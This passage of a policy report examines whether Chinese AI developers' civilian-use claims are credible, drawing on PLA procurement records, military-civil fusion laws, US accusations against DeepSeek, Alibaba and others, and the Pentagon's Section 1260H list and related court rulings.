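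Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". That was presumably true, but as Pomfret and Pang observed, the company had few ways of enforcing the policy on models it had made public. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, makes the same point about the terms for the later Llama 3. ChatBIT came to light because the researchers chose to publish their work. Two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aviation company that the United States links to the PLA, likewise revealed in a paper that they had used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare. A military unit that wanted to keep such work secret could choose not to publish it.

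A few days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. One contractor, Scale AI, was already fine-tuning Llama for tasks that included "planning operations and identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities". Clegg also suggested that language models could "streamline complicated logistics and planning", which is roughly what Northquay's model does.

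Clegg mentioned neither the ban on military use nor ChatBIT. Nothing in the announcement shows that the Chinese papers prompted it, and partnerships with so many contractors must have taken longer than a weekend to arrange. Engadget reported in *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* that Meta offered similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By September 2025, the company was also working with Anduril on wearable devices for American soldiers, according to Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

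Meta may well have meant its original ban, but the ban stopped being a general rule when Meta made an exception for its own government. Kot's indicators would also have been little help in predicting ChatBIT, since Meta was neither a Chinese company nor a PLA contractor. A rival can learn something about the developer's plans from a declaration about an open-weight model, but almost nothing about the model's users. The same applies to Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, which the PLA reportedly uses.

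Open weights let foreign experts test what the actual model can do for as long as they like, instead of relying on the developer's description or on a service that the developer could alter. They may also worry less about a model that their own army can download. But open weights do not help anyone find out what a particular army is doing with its copy.

### The traces that military use leaves

The prediction of a dead zone may be too sweeping, because a general-purpose model is only one part of a military system and the other parts can be easier to recognise. Hickey gives hardware his highest rating for distinguishability, because weapons are specialised and armies have to test and deploy them. Aerial drones, for example, have little room for computing equipment and cannot wait for a distant server to reply, so in 2024 they used different models from the ones behind office assistants.

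Converting a civilian model to military use also takes work. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) reports that experts disagree about how easily armed forces can adapt civilian technology, and that sophisticated AI weapons remain difficult to build. Classified deployment requires secure networks, security-cleared staff and usually a contract. Each is a possible lead for a foreign intelligence service, and AI may help analysts connect these leads. Hickey argues that deception becomes harder when a state has to fake consistent satellite images, radio signals and documents.

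The evidence that is easiest to see is often the least useful for judging purpose. A data centre is easy to see, but it looks much the same whether its users are planning deliveries or air strikes. Fine-tuning data and usage logs would be far more informative, but a rival can normally get them only by spying or by being given access. Weapons interfaces are the best evidence, but many military jobs that suit a language model, such as summarising intelligence or planning supplies, do not involve a weapon.

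A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a rival begins with a 0.5 probability that a system has no military use, then searches for evidence of such use and finds none. Let p be the chance that the search would have uncovered military use if there had been any, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives:

Probability of no military use = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p))

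If p is 0.9, as it might be for a programme to build battleships, the probability rises to about 0.91. If p is 0.1, which seems more realistic for software that plans cargo routes, it rises only to about 0.53. There was nothing to find at Northquay, but a rival who looked hard and found nothing would have learned very little.

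## What military-civil fusion does, and what the evidence shows

Software leaves few traces of military use, so American officials often judge a Chinese AI company by the country it operates in. MCF is one of their main reasons for suspicion. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers "must" share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai responded in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that no such law existed and that MCF was still mostly an ambition. Researchers have since collected thousands of PLA purchasing records, which are much better evidence of whether MCF is being put into practice than of whether the law requires companies to share technology.

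### From Deng's factories to Xi's strategy

MCF grew out of "civil-military integration", a policy Deng Xiaoping introduced in 1978 that encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. President Hu Jintao introduced MCF in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a change in the policy's aim. Deng wanted the arms makers to help the civilian economy, which Kot would call spin-off. Xi also wants civilian companies and technology to strengthen the PLA, which is spin-on.

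Kania and Laskai take this long history mainly as evidence of how hard the task is. In the 1990s and 2000s, private companies struggled to raise the capital for defence work. Generals kept buying from state-owned firms, sometimes because of graft or familiarity, even where private companies may have had something better. Kania and Laskai therefore saw Xi's campaign as a response to stalled reforms rather than a sign of strength. Chinese leaders have used the term MCF less often in public in recent years, for unclear reasons, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the leaders' goals for the defence sector.

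### What it asks of a private company

A central commission created in 2017 oversees the strategy. A private company is more likely to deal with the instruments below than with the commission. Local governments run many of these in their own way.

| Instrument | What a company can gain | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial parks and innovation centres | A site near military suppliers and researchers | Move there or join shared projects |
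| Investment funds | Capital from the state and commercial investors | Work on the state's technology priorities |
| Procurement platforms | Notice of PLA tenders | Compete with other bidders |
| Licences | Permission to do weapons or classified work | Meet secrecy rules and, for some licences, have no foreign investors |
| Standards for domestic technology | Recognition as a domestic supplier | Use Chinese chips and components |

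Since 2015 the authorities have set up more than 35 military-civil fusion funds, with a planned total of about $68.5 billion. But Kania and Laskai found signs that some funds do not spend what they raise and may overstate how much they have. They also suspected that some of the money goes back to the state-owned defence industry.

The licences matter more for frontier AI. About 1,000 private companies held the certificate for developing or producing advanced weapons in 2016. When Kania and Laskai wrote, a company with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong or Macau, could not get the licences it needed to participate fully in MCF. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 moved its stock market listing from the United States to China, apparently to prove its loyalty. The restriction on foreign investment gives some weight to Alibaba's argument in court that it has no military licence. But not every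 supplier needs one, and officials might make an exception for a company they valued enough.

Standards are a less visible part of military-civil fusion. An industry standards association runs a framework that promotes domestically made computing equipment. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells servers built mainly on Huawei chips, is the only wholly private firm in the framework. The company can also bid for classified projects, and it has won one of the largest PLA contracts for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

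### What the laws compel

MCF appears in the Communist Party's constitution, not the country's. That document binds only party members and lists MCF among the strategies they are to carry out. China's legislature had a draft law on MCF by autumn 2018 but made little progress with it over the next two years. Kania and Laskai point out that Beijing would hardly need to work on such a law if it already had the powers Pompeo described.

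People who believe that companies must cooperate therefore rely on broader security laws:

- National Defense Law (1997, since revised), Article 9: anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations" faces legal responsibility.
- National Security Law (2015), Article 11: enterprises have "duties and obligations to safeguard national security".
- National Intelligence Law (2017), Article 7: organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law.
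- Data Security Law (2021), Article 35: organisations must cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations, after an approval procedure.

Only the data law describes a concrete request, in which an agency asks for data and the company provides it. An AI company's usage logs would clearly count as data, and its model's parameters arguably would too. But the article gives this power to the police and state security agencies, not to the PLA. None of the four articles requires a company to build something for the PLA or to hand over its technology.

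The reach of such duties is disputed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, said that Alibaba "has no choice" but to give the Communist Party customer data and information about security flaws (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). Kania and Laskai accept that officials could stretch the vague articles to cover defence technology, but they doubt that the laws work this way in practice. Companies have resisted much narrower requests. When China's internet regulator demanded user data from Didi, a ride-hailing company, Didi first hesitated and then printed the data on paper to make it harder to use. Alibaba and Tencent at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme.

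However, Kania and Laskai also say that the Chinese state does not need a law to get a technology it really wants, because it can pressure a company outside the courts. Such a company has much less chance of legal redress than an American one. Kania and Laskai therefore hardly differ from Moolenaar on whether the PLA could obtain a particular model in an emergency. They disagree about how often such transfers happen, which affects the chance of diversion (d in the earlier calculation).

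Kania and Laskai expect coercion to be rare because it achieves little. It might extract a single invention, but it cannot make thousands of suppliers work together on a complex weapon. This is a good argument about fighter jets but a weaker one about frontier AI, because a trained model is much more like the single invention. Its developer can hand it over as a file, and the PLA can then find other companies to adapt it.

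### Who wins the PLA's contracts

The PLA publishes notices of some of its purchases. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards published between January 2023 and December 2024. They defined "AI-related" broadly, so the notices cover drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used the language models to extract the winners' names, and checked a sample by hand.

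In total, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more. They counted a subsidiary's contracts as its parent company's if the subsidiary named its parent. They sorted these repeat winners into state-owned enterprises, research institutions (mostly universities) and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

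| | Organisations | Contracts won | Total stated value | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The study's averages imply the figure of about 410. Many notices gave no value, including 36% of those for research institutions.)

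Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of the repeat winners. They won nearly half of the contracts awarded to repeat winners, but about 26% of the stated value. Eleven of the 15 most successful organisations were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, the defence company that formed joint ventures with American firms, won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20.

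A "nontraditional" company can still have ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, counts as nontraditional because it does not describe itself as state-owned. But a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments soon invested heavily in it. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

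Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rated 29 as high or very high risks for their military links. It rated 14 as medium or low risks and did not list the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. A foreign university that relied on these ratings could have believed that its Chinese partner did little for the PLA.

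Public notices also leave out classified purchases, and the researchers lacked a set of contracts from early 2023. A company that does well in public tenders may later win private ones, which often pay better. The stated values total only $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The notices also don't show whether a product worked, or whether the PLA ever used it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. Those documents contain more about what the PLA wants, but a request is even weaker evidence of a working system than a contract.

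### What this does to the sceptical case

Kania and Laskai cite an estimate by Chinese experts that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did any defence work in 2019, up from less than 1% in 2010. This estimate can't be compared directly with CSET's 72%, which is the share of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers that report no state ownership.

Both could be true in the same year. Suppose a country had 50,000 private technology companies, and 1,000 of them supplied the army, which had 1,400 suppliers in all. Those 1,000 would be 2% of the companies but 71% of the suppliers. A rival who knew only the 2% figure would rightly expect a randomly chosen company to be civilian, and one who knew only the 71% figure would rightly expect the army to buy much of its technology from private firms.

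The later evidence weakens the claim that barriers keep private companies out. Private firms won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools that Cheung and Lau found. Tengden sold the PLA's Rocket Force a complete combat drone, although major weapons contracts had historically gone only to state-owned companies. The PLA also published about 20% more AI-related awards from May to December 2024 (1,249) than in the same months of 2023 (1,039).

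Other barriers remain. State-owned firms win the most valuable contracts and still face little competition for major weapons. The PLA has also had problems with private suppliers. It barred 100 Trust from military procurement for a year after the company submitted false documents in a bid. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether MCF caused the changes they found, since China's private technology sector was growing quickly anyway.

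The largest change since 2021 is probably that the PLA can now benefit from a frontier developer's work without overcoming any of these barriers. A developer with foreign investors may be unable to get a licence, and may not want one. But if it publishes its model, a company such as 100 Trust can build a military tool from it and handle the licensing itself. Kania and Laskai expected something like this when they noted that military users could draw on openly shared AI resources in both China and the United States. Their account of the barriers between companies and the PLA may still be largely correct, but it is now much less reassuring.

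### Three grades of evidence

Three accusations about DeepSeek require different evidence and damage different parts of a civilian-use claim: that the PLA uses DeepSeek, that DeepSeek supports the PLA, and that DeepSeek answers to Beijing. A newspaper might report them as if they were one accusation.

| Grade | What would show it | Effect on the developer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA runs a published model | Tenders, research papers or working systems that name the model | Disproves the claim about use but shows nothing about the developer's intent |
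| The PLA buys from the developer | A contract with the developer, a payment to it or services from its staff | Also undermines the claim about intent |
| The state directs the developer's work | Orders, assigned projects or officials who choose what it researches | Disproves the claim about control |

The best public evidence concerns the PLA's use of published models. This is partly because armies advertise for suppliers, which leaves a public record that secret orders do not. The lack of public evidence for the other two grades therefore does not clear a company.

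### DeepSeek

There is little doubt that PLA units want DeepSeek's models and that some have hired companies to build tools with them. Cheung and Lau counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months of 2025. Reuters (carried by Taipei Times, 2025) could not verify all the tenders, but its own review also found PLA-linked demand for Huawei chips. McFaul and Bresnick describe further requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translating, writing documents, and analysing flight paths and images. Others asked for help with controlling groups of unmanned vehicles or with propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber range, a training site for computer attack and defence.

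McFaul and Bresnick use these documents to argue for stricter American controls on chips, but they say their sources do not support comprehensive claims about how widely the PLA has adopted AI. They also distinguish the PLA's contracts with private vendors from its adoption of open models such as DeepSeek's.

PLA specialists disagree about the models. Experts at its artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They think the smaller V3 would fit better, but it reasons less deeply and sometimes gives risky advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others worry that an enemy could manipulate an open model. DeepSeek may have been no more involved in this activity than Meta was in ChatBIT. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA very likely also uses models from Meta and OpenAI.

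The claim that DeepSeek itself helps the PLA comes from the US government. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. According to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China's military, evading export controls*, the official added that this went "above and beyond open-source access". If so, this support would belong in the second grade. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the PLA and the wider defence industry, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the procurement data (Taipei Times, 2025).

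The 150 mentions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a unit that asks 100 Trust for a server able to run DeepSeek's model creates a record containing DeepSeek's name, and DeepSeek may never hear about it. The alleged services to research institutions would be much more serious, since someone at the company would have to provide them, but the official gave no contract or example that an outsider could check. The government may well have better evidence that it cannot publish without exposing a source. A year later, Washington nearly restricted exports to the company on these grounds but held back to avoid raising tensions with China, according to Collins's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (2026). In October 2026 it told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After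 US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reported China's objections. These decisions show how worried American officials are, but they are not public evidence of a sale.

There is even less public evidence of state direction. CyberScoop reports that DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou and has ties to state-linked organisations such as Zhejiang Lab. Membership of the corridor may bring subsidies and useful contacts, but it does not mean that officials choose what DeepSeek works on. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's leading commercial labs, not its government, develop the country's most capable models.

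### Alibaba

PLA units have also asked for Alibaba's Qwen models. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, for research using Qwen and DeepSeek models. As with DeepSeek, this is evidence about the PLA's choices, not Alibaba's.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported a much more serious accusation, made in a White House memo, that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military "operations" against American targets. According to TRT World, the memo also accused the company of giving the authorities and the PLA customer data such as IP addresses and payment records. Barchart's *White House Memo Alleges Alibaba Aided Chinese Military Cyber Operations* adds that the memo accused Alibaba of providing AI services to the PLA, and Alibaba employees of passing on knowledge of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are security flaws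 still unknown to the software's maker.

If the memo is accurate, Alibaba belongs at least in the second grade. But Bloomberg Government's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) reports that the Financial Times could not independently verify the claims and that the memo did not identify the targets. Most of the details concern data and hacking, and only the vaguest accusation, the reference to AI services, bears on whether Qwen is a civilian model.

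Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and described the leak as a malicious attempt to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). The memo was dated 1 November, soon after Trump met Xi, so Alibaba's theory could explain why somebody leaked it then, but it gives no reason to think the intelligence is wrong. Alibaba could issue the same denial if the claims were true, so a rival can learn almost nothing from it. The unpublished intelligence could be much more informative, but only someone who has seen it can judge. Outsiders should therefore treat Alibaba's direct supply of the PLA as alleged and unproven, even though the Pentagon later put the company on its list of Chinese military companies.

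Older evidence suggests some contact between Alibaba and the defence sector. Kania and Laskai reported that Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres meant to promote MCF, and that one of the company's vice presidents had taken part in a conference on military big data. This makes a commercial relationship with the PLA more plausible, but the conference is weak evidence because executives attend many of them.

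### Zhipu, iFlytek and Moonshot

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, develops the GLM models. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on their joint investigation into Chinese AI. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises their findings about the PLA. In October 2024 a military unit asked for GLM models to run on an office network, which again shows only that the PLA wanted a published model. But the committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently that August. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact.

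A unit that only wanted to download the model would not need to visit, so the visits are evidence of a relationship. But the committees did not report what the participants discussed, which could have been a purchase, a technical problem or instructions for Zhipu. The visits are therefore not enough to place Zhipu firmly in the second or third grade. A contract, or an account from someone who attended, would be far more useful than another record of a visit.

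iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the speech and language technology developer iFlytek, won 20 PLA contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor in CSET's data. One was for speech processing and translation, and another was for a decision-support system. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the buyers. Of these cases, this is the strongest public evidence that the PLA buys from a company close to a leading AI developer. The contracts have little to do with published models, but they would be hard to reconcile with a strict civilian-use claim from iFlytek.

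In September 2026 three American security agencies publicly accused Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, of copying the capabilities of American models on a large scale by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. They made the same accusation against DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the copying took place "Likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies added that better Chinese models strengthen China's military, but that would be true of any good Chinese model. Even if the accusation is correct, it doesn't show that Moonshot did military work or that the government ordered the copying.

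The House committees come closer to claiming that the state directs AI developers. In their joint report, they say that leading Chinese developers rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power while making heavy losses (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also note that China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This is good evidence that the state wants companies to publish their models and helps to pay for it, but not that it sets Moonshot's or DeepSeek's research agenda, let alone gives them military tasks. But a developer that depends on the state for money and computing power will find it harder to refuse such a task later.

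## How American rules turn ties into a presumption of military use

For most of the 1990s and 2000s, American officials let civilian buyers in China have products that they refused to the PLA, relying on the buyers' own account of what the products were for. Kot traces how this policy gave way to controls on the whole country. American law now also treats links with the Chinese state as grounds for calling a company military, whether or not the PLA uses its products.

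### Selling to civilians

In earlier decades the difference between civilian and military buyers hardly mattered. The United States sold China almost nothing until 1971, because officials assumed that any trade would strengthen the Chinese army. In the 1980s American officials wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and let it buy torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and help modernising its fighter jets.

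The arms sales ended after the PLA's crackdown on protesters in June 1989. American companies still wanted to sell China computers and telecoms equipment, and foreign competitors would have made those sales instead. Officials therefore set easier terms for civilian buyers than for military ones. Under rules introduced in 1996, a Chinese civilian buyer could import a computer rated at up to 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) without a licence, while the limit for a military buyer was 2,000. A machine rated at 5,000 needed a licence if it was going to an army laboratory, but not if it was going to a bank.

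Rules like this depend on end-use assurances, which are in effect intended-use declarations attached to a sale. The buyer states what it will do with a product and who will use it, and usually promises not to pass it on. Officials can ask to visit the buyer later, but a visit inside China needs Beijing's cooperation. Visitors could count the computers but would struggle to find out what they had been calculating.

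The Commerce Department kept this approach in its "China Rule" of 2007. It would approve sales for civilian use and generally refuse those that made a "direct and significant contribution" to Chinese military capabilities. In 20 sensitive product categories, exporters needed a licence if they knew or had reason to suspect that a product was for military use, or if the government told them it was. An exporter who asked few questions might therefore apply for fewer licences. The department also let some trusted civilian buyers receive some products without a licence. Even in 2020, by one estimate that Kot cites, 97.9% of the $22.6 billion in controlled dual-use exports to China were shipped without a licence.

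Kot thinks the distinction looked workable because managers of China's state-owned companies were gaining autonomy and private business was growing. But defence groups' commercial spin-offs were also using their civilian appearance to buy foreign technology. Some Americans had reasons not to dwell on this. Officials in the "Run Faster" coalition argued that exports kept American technology companies strong, and that the American military depended on those companies. Their argument worked only if the exports did not directly help the PLA. Many Western commentators also expected trade to make China more liberal. It was therefore convenient to believe Chinese civilian claims, though now it may be convenient to doubt them.

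### Controls on a whole country

During Xi's rule, American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Once MCF became a national strategy, even an honest civilian buyer might later supply the military, and no statement made at the time of sale could rule this out.

At first the government responded by adding more buyers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to particular organisations. Kot counted 132 Chinese entries connected with military end use in May 2019 and 712 in March 2025. This increase accounts for about two-thirds of the Chinese additions he classified. The official justifications for 175 Chinese companies cite military-civil fusion by name. Listing companies one by one becomes impractical if officials suspect far more of them than they can investigate.

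On 7 October 2022, the department imposed licensing requirements on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment bound for anywhere in China. It had long restricted chips designed for weapons, but the new controls also covered ordinary commercial products, on the grounds that these could help the PLA design weapons and speed up its planning and logistics. According to Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, two export-control specialists whom Kot quotes, officials saw China's ability to produce such chips as a risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". An October 2023 update to the controls referred explicitly to MCF.

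A hospital in Chengdu that wanted the chips for reading X-rays could need a licence even if it proved it was telling the truth. The requirement would not depend on US officials suspecting the hospital of lying or of having any link to the army.

Distrust of assurances may not fully explain the controls. One analyst quoted by Kot believed their aim was to "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer". Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, insisted in 2023 that they were not meant to stifle China's modernisation. Like Chinese claims of civilian use, her assurance was a statement of intent that the other side could not easily check.

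### What makes a company "military"

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, while Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act deals mainly with companies that sell in the United States. It requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating there, directly or indirectly, so a Chinese tank factory with no American business would not be listed. To be listed, a company must also do ordinary business, such as manufacturing, exporting or providing commercial services, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

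The company must also have a link to the Chinese state. It qualifies if certain military, security or government bodies own it, control it or have an affiliation with it. It also qualifies as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Congress widened the definition of a contributor in 2024, as Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, an appeals court opinion, explains. The Pentagon used the following links in June 2026:

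| Link that makes a company a "contributor" | Examples |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Alibaba, Baidu |
| Affiliation with SASAC, the commission that supervises state-owned companies | Norinco Group |
| Affiliation with the PLA, the defence-industry regulator or the Ministry of State Security | CASIC (aerospace), Qihoo 360 |
| Knowingly receiving state help connected with military-industrial planning, including awards such as "Little Giant" or "Single Champion" | Unitree (robots), JA Solar |
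| Being in, or affiliated with, a military-civil fusion enterprise zone | BYD (electric cars) |
| Holding a military production licence | Geosun |

The Pentagon gave the same public reasons for Alibaba and Baidu. Both are indirectly affiliated with SASAC, and both count as contributors because of their affiliation with the industry ministry. For Tencent, it gave only an indirect affiliation with the PLA. It did not explain what any of these affiliations consisted of, and it mentioned no AI model, military contract or military use of a product. Even Norinco, one of China's largest arms makers, counts as a contributor because of its affiliation with SASAC rather than its weapons production.

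The June list has 188 companies, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military* (2026) explains that the Pentagon added 65 names and removed 10 that it decided were not operating in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had posted a version naming Alibaba and Baidu in February but withdrew it within minutes and gave no reason. The only notable difference DLA Piper (2026) found between the two versions was that two memory-chip makers kept their places in June. The four-month delay therefore probably had little to do with new evidence about Alibaba.

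### What follows from listing

Section 1260H began as a reporting requirement, and Congress later added penalties, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) recounts. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies. From June 2027 it will also be barred from buying their products and services through third parties. Listed companies also lose access to contracts and grants from the Department of Homeland Security and to some support from the Department of Energy. The Pentagon may not hire a contractor whose lobbyists also work for a listed company.

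The direct ban may change little at first. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026) attributes this to how few of the listed companies are obvious Pentagon suppliers. The indirect ban could matter more, because an American contractor may have to find out who made the parts inside its products. Holland & Knight (2026) also warn that a listed company is more likely to be added to a separate Treasury list that restricts American investors. But investors seemed fairly calm in June, when Alibaba's American shares were down about 1% on the day of the announcement and Baidu's about 2%.

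### Denials that miss the charge

Alibaba, Baidu and BYD all said that the Pentagon had no basis for listing them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Alibaba said in its lawsuit that no board member had "any military affiliation" (Daily Sabah, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026). The Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" (WNYC, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese*). Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 17 June that Washington should stop politicising trade and technology and using them as weapons, as quoted in the Chinese business press (Xiao, *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*, 2026).

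Under the wording of the law, a company can be a "Chinese military company" without dealing with the military. The Pentagon's public reasons in Alibaba's case concern two civilian bodies, a ministry and a commission for state-owned companies, so Alibaba's denials could be true and still not rebut those reasons.

When the Pentagon updated the list in 2025, it said that the PLA seeks technology from companies, universities and research programmes that "appear to be civilian entities". The PLA's purchasing records show that this is true of some companies. But an official who starts from this premise cannot count a civilian appearance in a company's favour, because a disguised supplier and a real online retailer would look the same.

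### Can ties predict military use?

The best defence of the list is that it is a forecast. Evidence of military use tends to arrive late, if at all, and a planner who waits for it may not learn of that use until a war. Ties to the state exist before any military use, and outsiders can often see them. In Kot's theory, these ties also make diversion more likely, since a ministry that already funds or supervises a company knows whom to contact there.

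As a customer, the Pentagon also needs less proof than a court would need to convict, because if it wrongly rejects a Chinese battery supplier, it can usually buy from someone else. But the list is also addressed to people outside the Pentagon. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, called it "a warning to American businesses, all levels of government, and the American people", according to FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026). Evidence that justifies a cautious purchasing rule may not justify telling the public that a retailer is a military company, and the retailer bears most of the harm if that claim is wrong.

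Nobody seems to have checked how accurate the forecast is. A fair test would compare companies that have these ties with similar companies that don't, and count how many in each group later supplied the PLA. The CSET contract data gives some reason to doubt the forecast, since a test of state ownership alone would have missed most of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers. However, some of those suppliers probably had other ties that the law covers.

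The test may also include too many companies. "Affiliation" with the industry ministry is informative about a company if it means joint research projects. But if it only means complying with the ministry's rules, then, as Alibaba argues, every company operating in China is affiliated, and affiliation doesn't help distinguish likely army suppliers from other companies.

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, faced a similar problem. In January 2025 the Pentagon based its public case on the company's status as a National Enterprise Technology Center, a state award that brings tax breaks and subsidies. DJI, one of 1,636 such centres, argued that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan also had the award and made products with military applications, but were not on the list.

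The same criteria would catch ordinary American manufacturers if they named American institutions instead of Chinese ones. For example, an Ohio company that makes batteries for delivery vans might receive a tax credit that Congress created partly for national security reasons, win a federal award for promising small manufacturers, and rent space in a business park that the state government set up to attract defence suppliers. It would have at least two of the links in the table even if it had never sold a battery to the army.

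A defender of the list could reasonably reply that such links mean more in China, where the state can pressure a company and the courts offer it little protection. That argument suggests that the prediction of military use rests mostly on China's political system, and that the award and the business park add little to it. If so, the list is weak evidence of how one Chinese company differs from another, which an American company choosing a supplier would want to know.

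### What the courts have asked for

Judges have mostly examined the Pentagon's evidence and procedures. They have not ruled on whether Congress chose sensible criteria.

| Company | Ruling | Effect on the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (smartphones) | Injunction, March 2021 | The Pentagon removed the company that May |
| WuXi AppTec (biotechnology) | Preliminary injunction, 7 August 2026 | The Pentagon cannot enforce the listing while the case continues |
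| DJI (drones) | Appeal partly successful, 14 August 2026 | Still listed; a lower court must look again |
| Hesai (laser sensors) | Appeal successful, 18 August 2026 | Still listed; the Pentagon must hear the company's side |
| Alibaba | Preliminary injunction, 26 October 2026 | Still listed; the ruling covers lobbyists only |

Xiaomi was on an earlier list that barred Americans from investing in the companies it named. A judge found that the Pentagon lacked "substantial evidence" of the company's ties to the PLA, according to The Epoch Times' *Chinese Military Firms Challenge Pentagon to Reverse Trump’s Investment Ban* (2021). Kot writes that the Pentagon removed Xiaomi and Hesai voluntarily, without a court ruling, which led some analysts to suspect that it wanted to protect classified intelligence. But Xiaomi had already won an injunction, and the Pentagon put Hesai back on the list the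 same day.

WuXi AppTec's case is the most encouraging for Alibaba. The Pentagon had cited indirect ownership by SASAC and indirect affiliation with the PLA and the defence-industry regulator. The judge found all three rationales factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The facts of Alibaba's case are different, but there too the Pentagon relies on an indirect link to SASAC.

DJI's case tested civilian-use claims more directly. The company bans military use of its drones. In September 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing and wrote, "Whether or not DJI's policies prohibit military use is irrelevant" (Ha, 2025, *DJI loses lawsuit over classification as Chinese military company*). He pointed to modified DJI drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. He had a point, since a ban is weak evidence of how a product is used if armies can ignore it, as the PLA researchers who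 built ChatBIT ignored Meta's. But the same reasoning would make Meta a contributor to China's defence industry.

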